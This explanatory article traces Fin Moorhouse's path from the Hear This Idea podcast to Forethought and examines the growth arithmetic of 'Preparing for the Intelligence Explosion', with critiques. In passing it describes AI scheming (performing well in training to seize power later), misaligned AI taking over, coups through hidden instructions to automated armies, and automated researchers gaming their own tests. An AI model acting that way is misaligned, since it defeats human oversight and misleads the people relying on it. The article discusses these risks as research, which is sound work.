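# Fin Moorhouse's move from the Hear This Idea podcast to intelligence-explosion research at Forethought

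## How Moorhouse came to Forethought, and the wider turn toward AI

Fin Moorhouse is a researcher at Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how the world could handle a very fast transition to advanced AI. He joined from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and before that worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. In 2020 he and Luca Righetti started *Hear This Idea*, an interview podcast on philosophy, the social sciences and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. He and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (March 2025), on the prospect of a century of technological progress in a decade, and "No Easy Eutopia" (August 2025), on why survival alone may not bring a very good future.

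Much of this work starts from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually argue that far more people could live in the centuries ahead than live now, so even a small change in how those centuries go would matter enormously. They have therefore worried most about existential risks, meaning events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These risks include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Between about 2022 and 2025, many longtermists came to expect AI to become decisive sooner, and they gave it more of their own time.

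### A research career with a podcast beside it

Moorhouse held research jobs for most of the podcast's run, rather than moving into research after it. In *Hear This Idea*, he and Luca Righetti introduced themselves in January 2020 as two undergraduates at Cambridge, where Moorhouse studied philosophy and Righetti economics. Both then became research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to CJLPA's contributor page, *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*.

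At the institute Moorhouse assisted Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century was about one in ten. AI was therefore already a familiar topic there, but Moorhouse's own subject was outer space. In *Space governance*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse (2022) argued that humanity's long-run future could lie in space and that a good outcome there is not guaranteed. The guide's topics include the division of resources, arms control, debris, and the danger of fixing the rules too early. In the abstract, Moorhouse also mentions transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more) as a source of both challenges and opportunities for space governance. In the published profile, 80,000 Hours rates the field "sometimes recommended",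 below its top priorities, and estimates that 400 to 500 people work on it directly.

A long 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast gives a rough picture of his interests at the time. The chapter list on the podcast's *Fin Moorhouse* page has 24 entries. Five concern space, and the only one that names AI is "Space Colonization & AI".

Moorhouse then went to Longview. The biography on Longview's *Fin Moorhouse* page mentions space governance, policy work with the United Nations and his years with Ord, but not AI. It also gives no dates. All the biographies of Moorhouse list his jobs in the same order, but they omit when each began. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name finm, still has the headline "Researcher @ Longview Philanthropy", but in the paragraph below it he calls himself a research fellow at Forethought.

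The best estimate is that Moorhouse joined Forethought between mid-2024, when the group began work, and March 2025. Forethought announced itself on 11 March 2025. The list of articles on its *Fin Moorhouse* page starts that day with "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", and in the discussion that followed the launch a colleague already spoke of him as one of the team. The estimate is still slightly uncertain, because co-writing a paper does not prove employment.

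Moorhouse kept working on space after the move. Forethought lists "Space Debris and Launch Denial" from December 2025, between two August 2025 essays with MacAskill ("No Easy Eutopia" and "Convergence and Compromise") and a January 2026 piece with Carlo Leonardo Attubato. Moorhouse started the study thinking that someone might deliberately fill Earth's orbit with debris to keep rivals out of space, and that this could matter a great deal for the long-run future. By the end, he thought it mattered much less than he had supposed, though still more than most people assume.

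### What the podcast's feed contains

The table uses the podcast's public feed to check how far the show itself moved toward AI. It covers the 84 numbered episodes in the feed as of April 2026 and leaves out a short introduction and five bonus recordings. Each episode counts once, under its main subject, based on the title or, where that is unclear, the show notes. The "AI" column includes only episodes whose titles mention AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning (training AI by reward).

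| Year | Episodes | AI | Chips, digital consciousness | Pandemics, biology | Animals, meat substitutes | Climate, energy | Global health, poverty | Effective altruism, careers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 2021 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
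| 2024 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 84 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 39 |

Nine of the podcast's 84 episodes (11%) have AI in the title, or 12 (14%) counting two on semiconductors and one on digital consciousness. Eight of the nine are among the 27 episodes published from 2023 on. The 57 episodes published through the end of 2022 include only one, a May 2021 conversation with the economist Phil Trammell about economic growth under transformative AI. Titles understate how often AI came up, since the hosts also raised it with guests who had come to talk about something else. Show notes for six of the eight 2024 episodes mention it, including one on global health research in which Jacob Trefethen of the funder Open Philanthropy was asked whether AI would soon do all the research anyway.

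The podcast's turn toward AI began on 24 February 2023, when Moorhouse and Righetti rebroadcast an 80,000 Hours article on AI catastrophe and told listeners that they were planning "a bunch of episodes on artificial intelligence". Three weeks later, the notes to an episode with Jaime Sevilla, who directs the forecasting group Epoch, explained that AI was likely to become transformatively powerful within our lifetimes and could then bring catastrophe unless people used it very carefully. The notes also mentioned the "crazy amount of progress" of the previous few months. They are the closest thing on record to a stated reason for turning toward AI, and they came two years before Moorhouse's first Forethought paper. However, they explained only a run of episodes, which had ended by July. The hosts had by then returned to other subjects, including evolution and human choice, the conservative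 legal movement, competition and malaria vaccines, with one episode on chips in between.

Two later AI episodes came out close to the move. In March 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed "scheming", the possibility that an AI performs well in training in order to gain power afterwards. In September 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, discussed explosive economic growth, including whether AI must automate research to cause it and whether shortages of power or data would stop it first. These topics are close to those of the 2025 paper. The two episodes don't clearly show a progression toward Forethought, because the podcast was still covering other subjects. An episode with Trefethen on global health came out six days before Besiroglu's, and the next three were about persuasion, measuring animal welfare, and institutions for innovation. The Forethought team also already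 existed by September 2024, so the Besiroglu interview may not predate the move.

The podcast did slow down, from 17 episodes in 2023 to 8 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. The hosts released an episode on cyberweapons on 13 March 2025, two days after Forethought's launch, and then nothing for more than seven months. On 1 November 2025, they released an interview with the economist Dean Spears about population decline and announced that they were back from a hiatus and would post "less frequently from now". They gave no reason. A new job is an obvious possible explanation, but the slowdown began in 2024, before any dated evidence of one.

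Moorhouse still interviews people. Forethought has its own podcast, ForeCast, on which its researchers and outside guests discuss their work, and Forethought's *Re-introducing ForeCast* names him as the main host. The show was still running in November 2026, when Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, carried an episode on whether American dominance in rocket launches could lock rivals out of space. Sources differ on whether he still hosts Hear This Idea. Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* page, written for an April 2026 event at Harvard, says he co-hosts it, while Toby, in *Will there be an intelligence explosion?*, introduced him as someone who "previously" did. Either description is fair, since the show releases two episodes a year.

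### What Moorhouse has said about the change

On his Foresight Institute page, Moorhouse describes himself as interested in "potentially neglected issues arising from AI progress". On his Roots of Progress Institute page, he mentions a background in effective altruism and past research on existential risks, space governance and pandemics, and describes his current work as "figuring out our potentially wild future".

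Moorhouse's fullest statement is a forum comment, posted as finm, about what working at Forethought is like. In it he raised the Hamming question, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming: which problems matter most in your field, and what excuse do you have for working on others? He wrote that the question is hard to dodge at an organisation with such a broad remit. He found this uncomfortable, because a researcher who isn't doing useful work has run out of excuses, but also very motivating. Among the drawbacks, he noted that Forethought does not teach well-defined skills the way a doctorate does. He also worried that its culture could become too insular, though he did not think it was much of a problem yet. He wanted applicants from law, physics, political science and machine learning who felt no tie to effective altruism.

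All of that describes a job he already had. Neither the comment nor any of the biographies explains why he left Longview or mentions a change of mind about AI, and the feed can't show his motive.

### Forethought and the organisations around it

MacAskill's change of view is better documented. He made the public case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), when he doubted that the present was an unusually pivotal moment in history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, he said he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capability driven largely by AI doing AI research.

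MacAskill's organisations shifted towards AI along with him, while keeping much the same philosophical interest. In 2018 he founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. The forum's wiki entry *Forethought Foundation* lists its research areas as longtermism, global catastrophic risk and affecting the long-run future. It closed in 2024, and the present Forethought grew out of it, keeping some of its legal and administrative structure and its name (the founders say they considered about 500 others). MacAskill set up the new organisation with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They called it an "AI macrostrategy" group, meaning that it works on the largest questions about where AI is heading and what to do first.

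The founders saw the work as urgent because, at launch, they thought it most likely that AI would do most AI research within two to eight years. They also thought that work outside alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was especially neglected, including work on the governance of new weapons, the rights of digital beings, the control of automated armies and the prevention of dictatorship. As a second line of work, the group would study what a very good future looks like and how to get there. Two wealthy donors, whom the group did not name, had provided enough money to last until about March 2026, and the group was looking for another $1–2 million.

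Forethought planned to stay small and write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, without lobbying policymakers directly. It has since relaxed this plan a little. According to comments under *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a post by a researcher six weeks into the job, Stefan Torges joined to turn papers into action, for example by getting AI companies to adopt safeguards. The group claims to have no party line, and one exchange after the launch supports this. A colleague believed that Moorhouse and Davidson were "pretty worried" about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their economies and governments bit by bit as AI takes over the work. The colleague was less convinced, expecting people to see it coming and act.

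80,000 Hours, which had long advised people on a range of causes, also turned toward AI. It announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) go well. Righetti came to AI through biosecurity. His November 2024 essay "OpenAI's CBRN Tests Seem Unclear" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) argued that OpenAI's published results did not show that its o1-preview model was unable to help novices make chemical and biological weapons.

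The Future of Humanity Institute had already worked on AI for years when it closed in April 2024. It shut after a long administrative conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising. Accounts of the wider turn toward AI often include the closure, but it is not evidence that anyone's priorities shifted. It did scatter people and leave a gap that Forethought's founders consciously tried to fill, naming the institute as one of their two models.

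These cases are also less independent than they look in a list. MacAskill co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Forethought, and Moorhouse and Righetti shared a podcast and an employer. If a few dozen people who read each other's drafts all turn to AI, that may be no stronger evidence than if one of them had. The older causes did not disappear, either. In April 2026, *EA Forum Digest #285* recommended "Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence", by MacAskill and Moorhouse, alongside MacAskill's "300,000 lives, 100 million hens, and a world still to save".

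### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks longtermists have their priorities wrong and that present problems have the better claim on the money and attention. A central part of the case, set out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is arithmetic. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same chance *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. The expected value of the future is then

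*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, while leaving later centuries unchanged raises the total to 4.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds exactly *fv*, whatever *r* is. Even eliminating the risk for a whole century is worth only one more century of human life. That is a great deal, but not astronomical, and it has to compete with malaria nets on cost and on how sure we are that the money does anything. This is awkward for longtermists in particular, because many of them believe the risk is high, and a high risk makes the later centuries they hope to save less likely to arrive.

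The standard response is that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this century, then surviving this century is worth about 1,000*v*, and the same cut from 20% to 18% gains 20*v*, two hundred times as much as before. Almost all of the astronomical value comes from that assumption. Thorstad considers it a questionable empirical claim, and longtermists need a reason to expect risk to drop so far and stay that low for so long.

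Fast AI progress is one possible reason. If the decisive transition comes within a decade or so and produces a stable, well-protected civilisation, then the present really is exceptional. But speed supports only the first of these conditions, since a short and dangerous transition could just as well lead to a future that stays dangerous. Forethought is also interested in making the future better, not only in making it more likely that there is one. That interest avoids part of the objection because it does not rest on lowering the risk of extinction. But the improvements would still need to last, since one that fades after a hundred years can benefit only those hundred years.

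## The argument for a century of progress in a decade

Whether the coming decades are exceptional depends a good deal on how much AI could speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in ten years or less. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. That decade would begin when AI reaches this level, which they call human-AI parity. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one, but most of the argument would still hold if it came later.

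### Where the 25-fold growth comes from

The argument starts from trends measured up to early 2025. Developers had increased the computation in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, though the 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Running a trained model (inference) became about ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The hardware available for inference grew about 2.5-fold a year.

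MacAskill and Moorhouse get their main growth estimate from the two inference trends. If a model needs a tenth as much computing power to run next year, and companies have 2.5 times as much hardware to run it on, they can run 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as the yearly growth in AI research effort, meaning the research-relevant thinking of all running AI systems, measured by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They don't also multiply by the training trends, because they assume that a year's progress in training goes entirely into running existing abilities with less computing power. In practice some of it makes models smarter, so they consider 25-fold an underestimate.

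The paper's claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort comes from dividing AI's annual growth of 2,400%, or 25-fold, by the human rate of about 4%. Measured in doublings, AI research effort still grows about 80 times faster, doubling about 4.6 times a year while human effort doubles once every 18 years. The growth rate also doesn't measure the starting size. In the paper's illustration, AI begins with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. At 25-fold a year, it would pass the world's ten million or so working researchers in about 17 months. At fivefold a year, it would take just under three years.

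They don't expect the trends to continue at their current pace. They estimate that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before hitting limits such as electricity supply, in which case AI research effort would grow an average of about 12-fold a year over the coming decade. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a warning that the returns to larger training runs may already be diminishing faster than before.

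### The software feedback loop

Algorithms could also improve faster than the trend. In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the resulting better AI improves it again, all without more hardware. Davidson, one of Forethought's founders, reduces this to the empirical question of how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software is like doubling the number of AI researchers. If each doubling of research input more than doubles software quality, every round supplies more researchers than the next one needs, so each round takes less time than the last. If it less than doubles software quality, each round takes longer and the burst of progress fades. For most inventions, this feedback fades very quickly. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 presumably helped Xerox's engineers work a little faster, but it did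 not lead to faster and faster improvements in photocopiers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which the return is generally above one, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. There seems to be a lot of room for improvement, since they very roughly estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. A loop could increase effective training compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) another million-fold within the decade.

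But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a software loop by definition adds none. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in AI research. That cuts the estimated return to research effort about threefold, to below one, and the loop would then slow down. The piece proposes measuring this directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Until someone does, the "roughly even" estimate mostly reflects uncertainty. The paper's main claim does not depend on the loop, though.

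### How much research a century takes

To get from research effort to technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a formula from growth economics:

*g* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015.

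The exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns. The exponent λ is below one because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". A hundred times as much effort in a year therefore yields only about thirty times as much progress. The exponent β represents "fishing out", the tendency for people to find the easy ideas first. With these values, each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

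In normal times research effort grows 4% a year, so technology grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of that multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. To fit the century into a decade, growth must be ten times as fast:

- Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to raise the growth rate tenfold.
- It must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas now get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over ten years, that is another factor of 29.

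Multiplying the two gives about 620, the source of the paper's figure of "600 or more". In reality, effort would climb gradually instead of leaping at the start. In the paper's numerical calculation for that case, effort has to roughly double every year, which comes to about 1,000-fold over the decade.

They then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power constraints have stopped training runs from growing and there is no software feedback loop. In the aggressive one, the loop works and there is still room to scale up.

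| Growth over the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 1,000x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000x | 10⁷x |
| Inference compute | 1,000x | 10,000x |
| AI research effort | 10⁷x (5x a year) | 10¹⁴x (25x a year) |

By their calculation, even the conservative case would bring more than three hundred years of progress in ten. Later in the same section, they describe that case as a "ten billion-fold" increase (10¹⁰). The figure should be about ten million, because 10,000 × 1,000 is 10⁷, and fivefold annual growth over ten years gives nearly the same result. The error appears in both the PDF and the web version. It overstates the margin of safety a thousandfold but doesn't overturn the conclusion.

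### Experiments and equipment

The formula so far covers only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, technicians and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore split research effort into cognitive labour, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If the physical part does not grow at all, cognitive labour has to make up the difference, and the requirement rises from 620-fold to 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold, which is consistent with the round figure of 10,000-fold that they adopt.

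The conservative case therefore exceeds the threshold by a factor of 1,000, but several modest changes would eliminate that margin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that a century of progress would still fit into the decade at less than half its conservative growth. However, half as many doublings gives only about 3,200-fold growth, which is enough if research depends only on thinking but too little if it also depends on experiments. With equipment fixed, the conservative case also falls short of a century of progress if the weight on cognitive labour is below about 0.4.

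In the forum post announcing the paper, finm and MacAskill (2025) said that the result holds even if "scaling of compute completely stops in the near term". In the conservative case, only training compute stops growing, while inference compute still grows 1,000-fold. If inference compute also stopped growing, only the 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would remain, which just meets the requirement.

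MacAskill and Moorhouse make their biggest concession in a note that credits Phil Trammell, the economist who had discussed AI and growth on *Hear This Idea* in 2021. They try a different formula there, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. This could happen if AI quickly finished the work that many researchers can do in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Even ignoring fishing out, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise technological growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The case looks weaker still because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, and the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress.

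They still think a century in a decade is more likely than not after parity. Progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug trials lag. If experiments are scarce, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought designing them and analysing the results. AI researchers could also be expert in many fields at once, or work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. These are good reasons to expect a large speed-up, but none of them is quantified, so they don't establish which formula is closer to the truth.

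### From technology to industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress a technology explosion. They expect it to lead to an industrial explosion, a similar rise in the growth of physical production. In today's factories, adding machines without adding workers eventually stops increasing output. If robots can do nearly all skilled manual work, including building more robots and factories, that limit goes away.

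One of their examples is a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a job paying $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours as an employee, so it produces about $250,000 of value a year, less perhaps $25,000 in running costs, and pays for itself in under six months. The price could also fall by about 97.5% with a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production, if robots follow the same learning curve as solar panels, which became about 20% cheaper with each doubling.

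Construction could be slower. They imagine automated factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. The robot example also assumes that the first robots can do the whole job. They expect a fairly gradual start because 2025 robots can't yet do this, and the paper compares their general dexterity to that of "an extremely drunk person". Most of the challenges they want people to prepare for could arise from the technology explosion alone.

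### A critic and a reply

Soon after the paper appeared, a cognitive science researcher who had argued against short AI timelines since 2018 published a detailed critique. One complaint was that the growth comparison is unfair because it counts improvements in AI researchers' hardware and software but not in human researchers' tools. That is true, but counting those tools would change little. If better tools doubled each person's output every decade, human research effort would grow about 11% a year, and by the paper's method AI research effort would still be growing about 200 times faster.

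The critic had a stronger point about extrapolation. The trends depend on one another, because investors will probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stop improving. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. The evidence for the software feedback loop came from four narrow areas of software. Two of them involve machine learning, and the evidence covered only ten years in one and four years in the other.

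The critic also doubted that high scores on coding tests and multiple-choice science questions show that models can do research. Models may have seen similar questions in training, and real research is much messier. A large Danish survey found that language models changed earnings and working hours by less than 1% in the 11 occupations it covered, and the critic knew of no case of language models significantly accelerating science.

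One of the paper's two authors replied, agreeing with much of this. It is unclear which one, so the estimates may not be Moorhouse's. The author put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at "maybe" 40%, a little below the paper's "roughly even". They thought it unlikely that by 2030 technology would be advancing ten times as fast across the board, or that AI would match people at every cognitive skill. They also accepted the gap between benchmarks and useful work, giving the example that if AI speeds up a fifth of a researcher's work a thousandfold and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher gets only about 25% more done.

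According to the reply, the main point was that continued AI progress could greatly speed up technology and growth after parity, if parity ever comes. The reply describes this as "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely", which is more cautious than the paper, where a century of progress in a decade "seems likely" as long as AI keeps scaling. Moorhouse appears to have published no later estimate.

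### Reed's objection

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce a system superhuman at everything. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the written record of the work is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice, so training on them is like learning chess from commentary instead of from games. More efficient learning doesn't help much if the relevant data don't exist.

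Reed argues that simulation would not fill the gap, because automated researchers in a data centre could not tell whether their simulated practice carried over to the real task. By aiming at their own tests, they would improve their scores and mistake that for general ability. Some of the information, such as what customers will buy, does not exist until people make choices in a real market. Reed therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

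If Reed is right, the aggressive scenario is much less plausible, because better AI software would not automatically lead to better biology or engineering. The conservative scenario is less affected, because it has no feedback loop and begins only once AI already matches human researchers, by whatever route. Reed's argument would mostly make parity arrive later and more unevenly. His argument is also weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without customer feedback.

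### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Progress on long tasks has been faster than the paper's trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months, and that models might automate many month-long tasks in three to six years. The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, it reported that the doubling time on its largely software tasks had fallen to about 3.6 months. The task length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, they would reach a working month around September 2027, slightly before the paper's earliest date.

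Costs have also fallen a little faster than the paper's tenfold a year. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Together with 2.5-fold growth in inference hardware, that would raise the paper's 25-fold figure to about 32-fold. But the critic's complaint about benchmarks applies here too, because a cheaper benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean cheaper research.

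The paper named mathematics among the fields that would speed up most, and events in 2026 bear this out. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). In early December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A team of AI agents had produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The critic's remark that language models had not significantly accelerated any science is now out of date.

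The warning about experiments has also held up. For a September 2026 study, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. Saving seven hours of a forty-hour week would raise output by about a fifth if nothing else limited it, far less than a tenfold speed-up.

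These results bear on how quickly AI is approaching parity and which fields it helps first, but they don't test what would happen after parity. The formula's exponents come from about 90 years in which research effort grew roughly 20-fold, and the conservative scenario applies them to a ten-million-fold increase in ten years. The ordinary and logarithmic formulas could both fit the historical record fairly well, yet their estimates for that decade could still differ by more than two centuries' worth of progress.

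## What the paper says to prepare for, and what cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse spend much of their paper arguing against what they call the "all or nothing" view, that because AI may soon pack decades of progress into a few years, people should work on alignment and leave everything else for later. They cite the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for this view.

### The case for working only on alignment

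One argument holds that only work on alignment will make a difference. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would take control if it were misaligned, and a treaty on asteroid mining would then not matter. If it were aligned, people could ask it for a better treaty than they could have written themselves. The paper's own growth estimates strengthen this argument. If AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after parity, whatever a few dozen people think up today is negligible compared with what will soon be available. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the reasoning in some cases. For instance, extra money for finding drugs by hand helps only until AI gets good at drug discovery.

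They answer that the argument skips the period before superintelligence and takes for granted who will control it. Someone could use weaker AI to seize a country or an AI company, and the superintelligence that followed might be perfectly aligned with whoever had seized power. Other solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. This is a good reply to the claim that only alignment is worth working on, but it doesn't settle how much effort other problems deserve. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely could accept all of it and still devote nearly all their effort to alignment.

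### Why speed is a problem in itself

In the paper's compressed version of the last century, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

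Faster technological progress is a problem because people don't speed up with it. If they also thought and talked ten times as fast, history would run the same course sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the same hundred years of invention while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace, ten months' worth of new technology would arrive during a month's delay.

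The comparison leaves out that Kennedy had no AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help a lot, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions down.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenge" for a development whose handling could shape how well the future goes and would be hard to reverse. They treat seven of these more or less as follows:

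- Misaligned AI systems could outwit the people trying to control them and take over. The paper covers this only briefly, because others have written so much about it.
- New weapons could make mass killing cheap. One insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- A regime could make its values permanent with AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers, or with treaties that machines enforce indefinitely.
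- Countries that cut corners on safety may grow faster, which pushes the others to follow. The same competition could also bring on gradual disempowerment.
- AI could persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so wary that they ignore good arguments. It could also help: in one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.
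- AI could make everyone much richer, but only if the gains don't all go to a few people.
- Many problems will be ones that nobody has thought of, just as hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen most of the century's challenges.

The other three get more space here because they are the strongest reasons not to wait. The first is concentration of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. An army and bureaucracy of loyal AI systems would remove that check. It could also make coups easier, since plotters could take over an automated army through a hidden instruction or a cyberattack without winning over any soldiers.

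Economic growth could concentrate power without violence. If two countries' economies both double every year and one is a year behind, it always has half the leader's output. If growth accelerates so that both double every six months, a country that is a year behind has only a quarter of the leader's output.

Digital minds raise a different difficulty, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Companies have reasons to mislead us in both directions, since customers want companions that seem to have feelings and owners would find it convenient if their AI denied having any. Even if people agreed that some AI systems deserved rights, rules made for humans would fit them badly. If each copy had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would win elections. Letting AI systems own property and make contracts might give them less reason to seize power, but could also give them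 a stronger position from which to try.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a temporary lead in space could become permanent. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could dwarf industry on Earth. Whoever got there first might come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. The two also think star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer. If so, the way they were first divided up could last indefinitely.

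### Which challenges can wait

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that people can leave a challenge to later AI unless the challenge will arrive, or a good way of dealing with it will disappear, before AI can handle it. Early work is also worthwhile if it changes how soon superintelligent help arrives, who can use it or what kind of advice it gives.

Most preparation for nanotechnology can wait. The technology could be extremely dangerous, since machines that build things atom by atom could also build weapons. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to arrive late in the technology explosion, when much better AI will be available to help, so they would have only a few people develop expertise now.

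Work on preventing concentration of power cannot wait, for two reasons. Power could become concentrated early, because people who already have money and authority could take over more easily with AI's help than AI systems could alone. The winners would then control superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. The best remedy, an agreement to share resources, may also become impossible. While the United States and China don't know which of them will be ahead, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

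That argument has a gap, because the two countries would have to make the deal before they knew who would win, and it would have to bind the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard and suggest that AI could help. But AI good enough to enforce the deal might arrive only after it was clear who was winning.

People can sometimes postpone a challenge. For example, if countries agreed not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, they could decide later how to share the stars, with advice from superintelligent AI.

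### What to do early

The table gives the paper's main proposals, apart from slowing the explosion itself.

| Proposal | Why start early |
|---|---|
| Build AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising leaders | A few months' head start could mean the tools arrive before the problems |
| Decide how AI should act in rare, high-stakes cases, such as a presidential order that may break the constitution | Early standards could carry over to superintelligent advisers |
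| Let officials use the best AI models and train them to do so | Procurement rules, secrecy rules and habits change slowly |
| Agree on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion | If each advance is modest, people may never agree that it has begun |
| Get responsible people into top jobs in AI companies and government | Terms of office last years, and replacing leaders takes months or longer |
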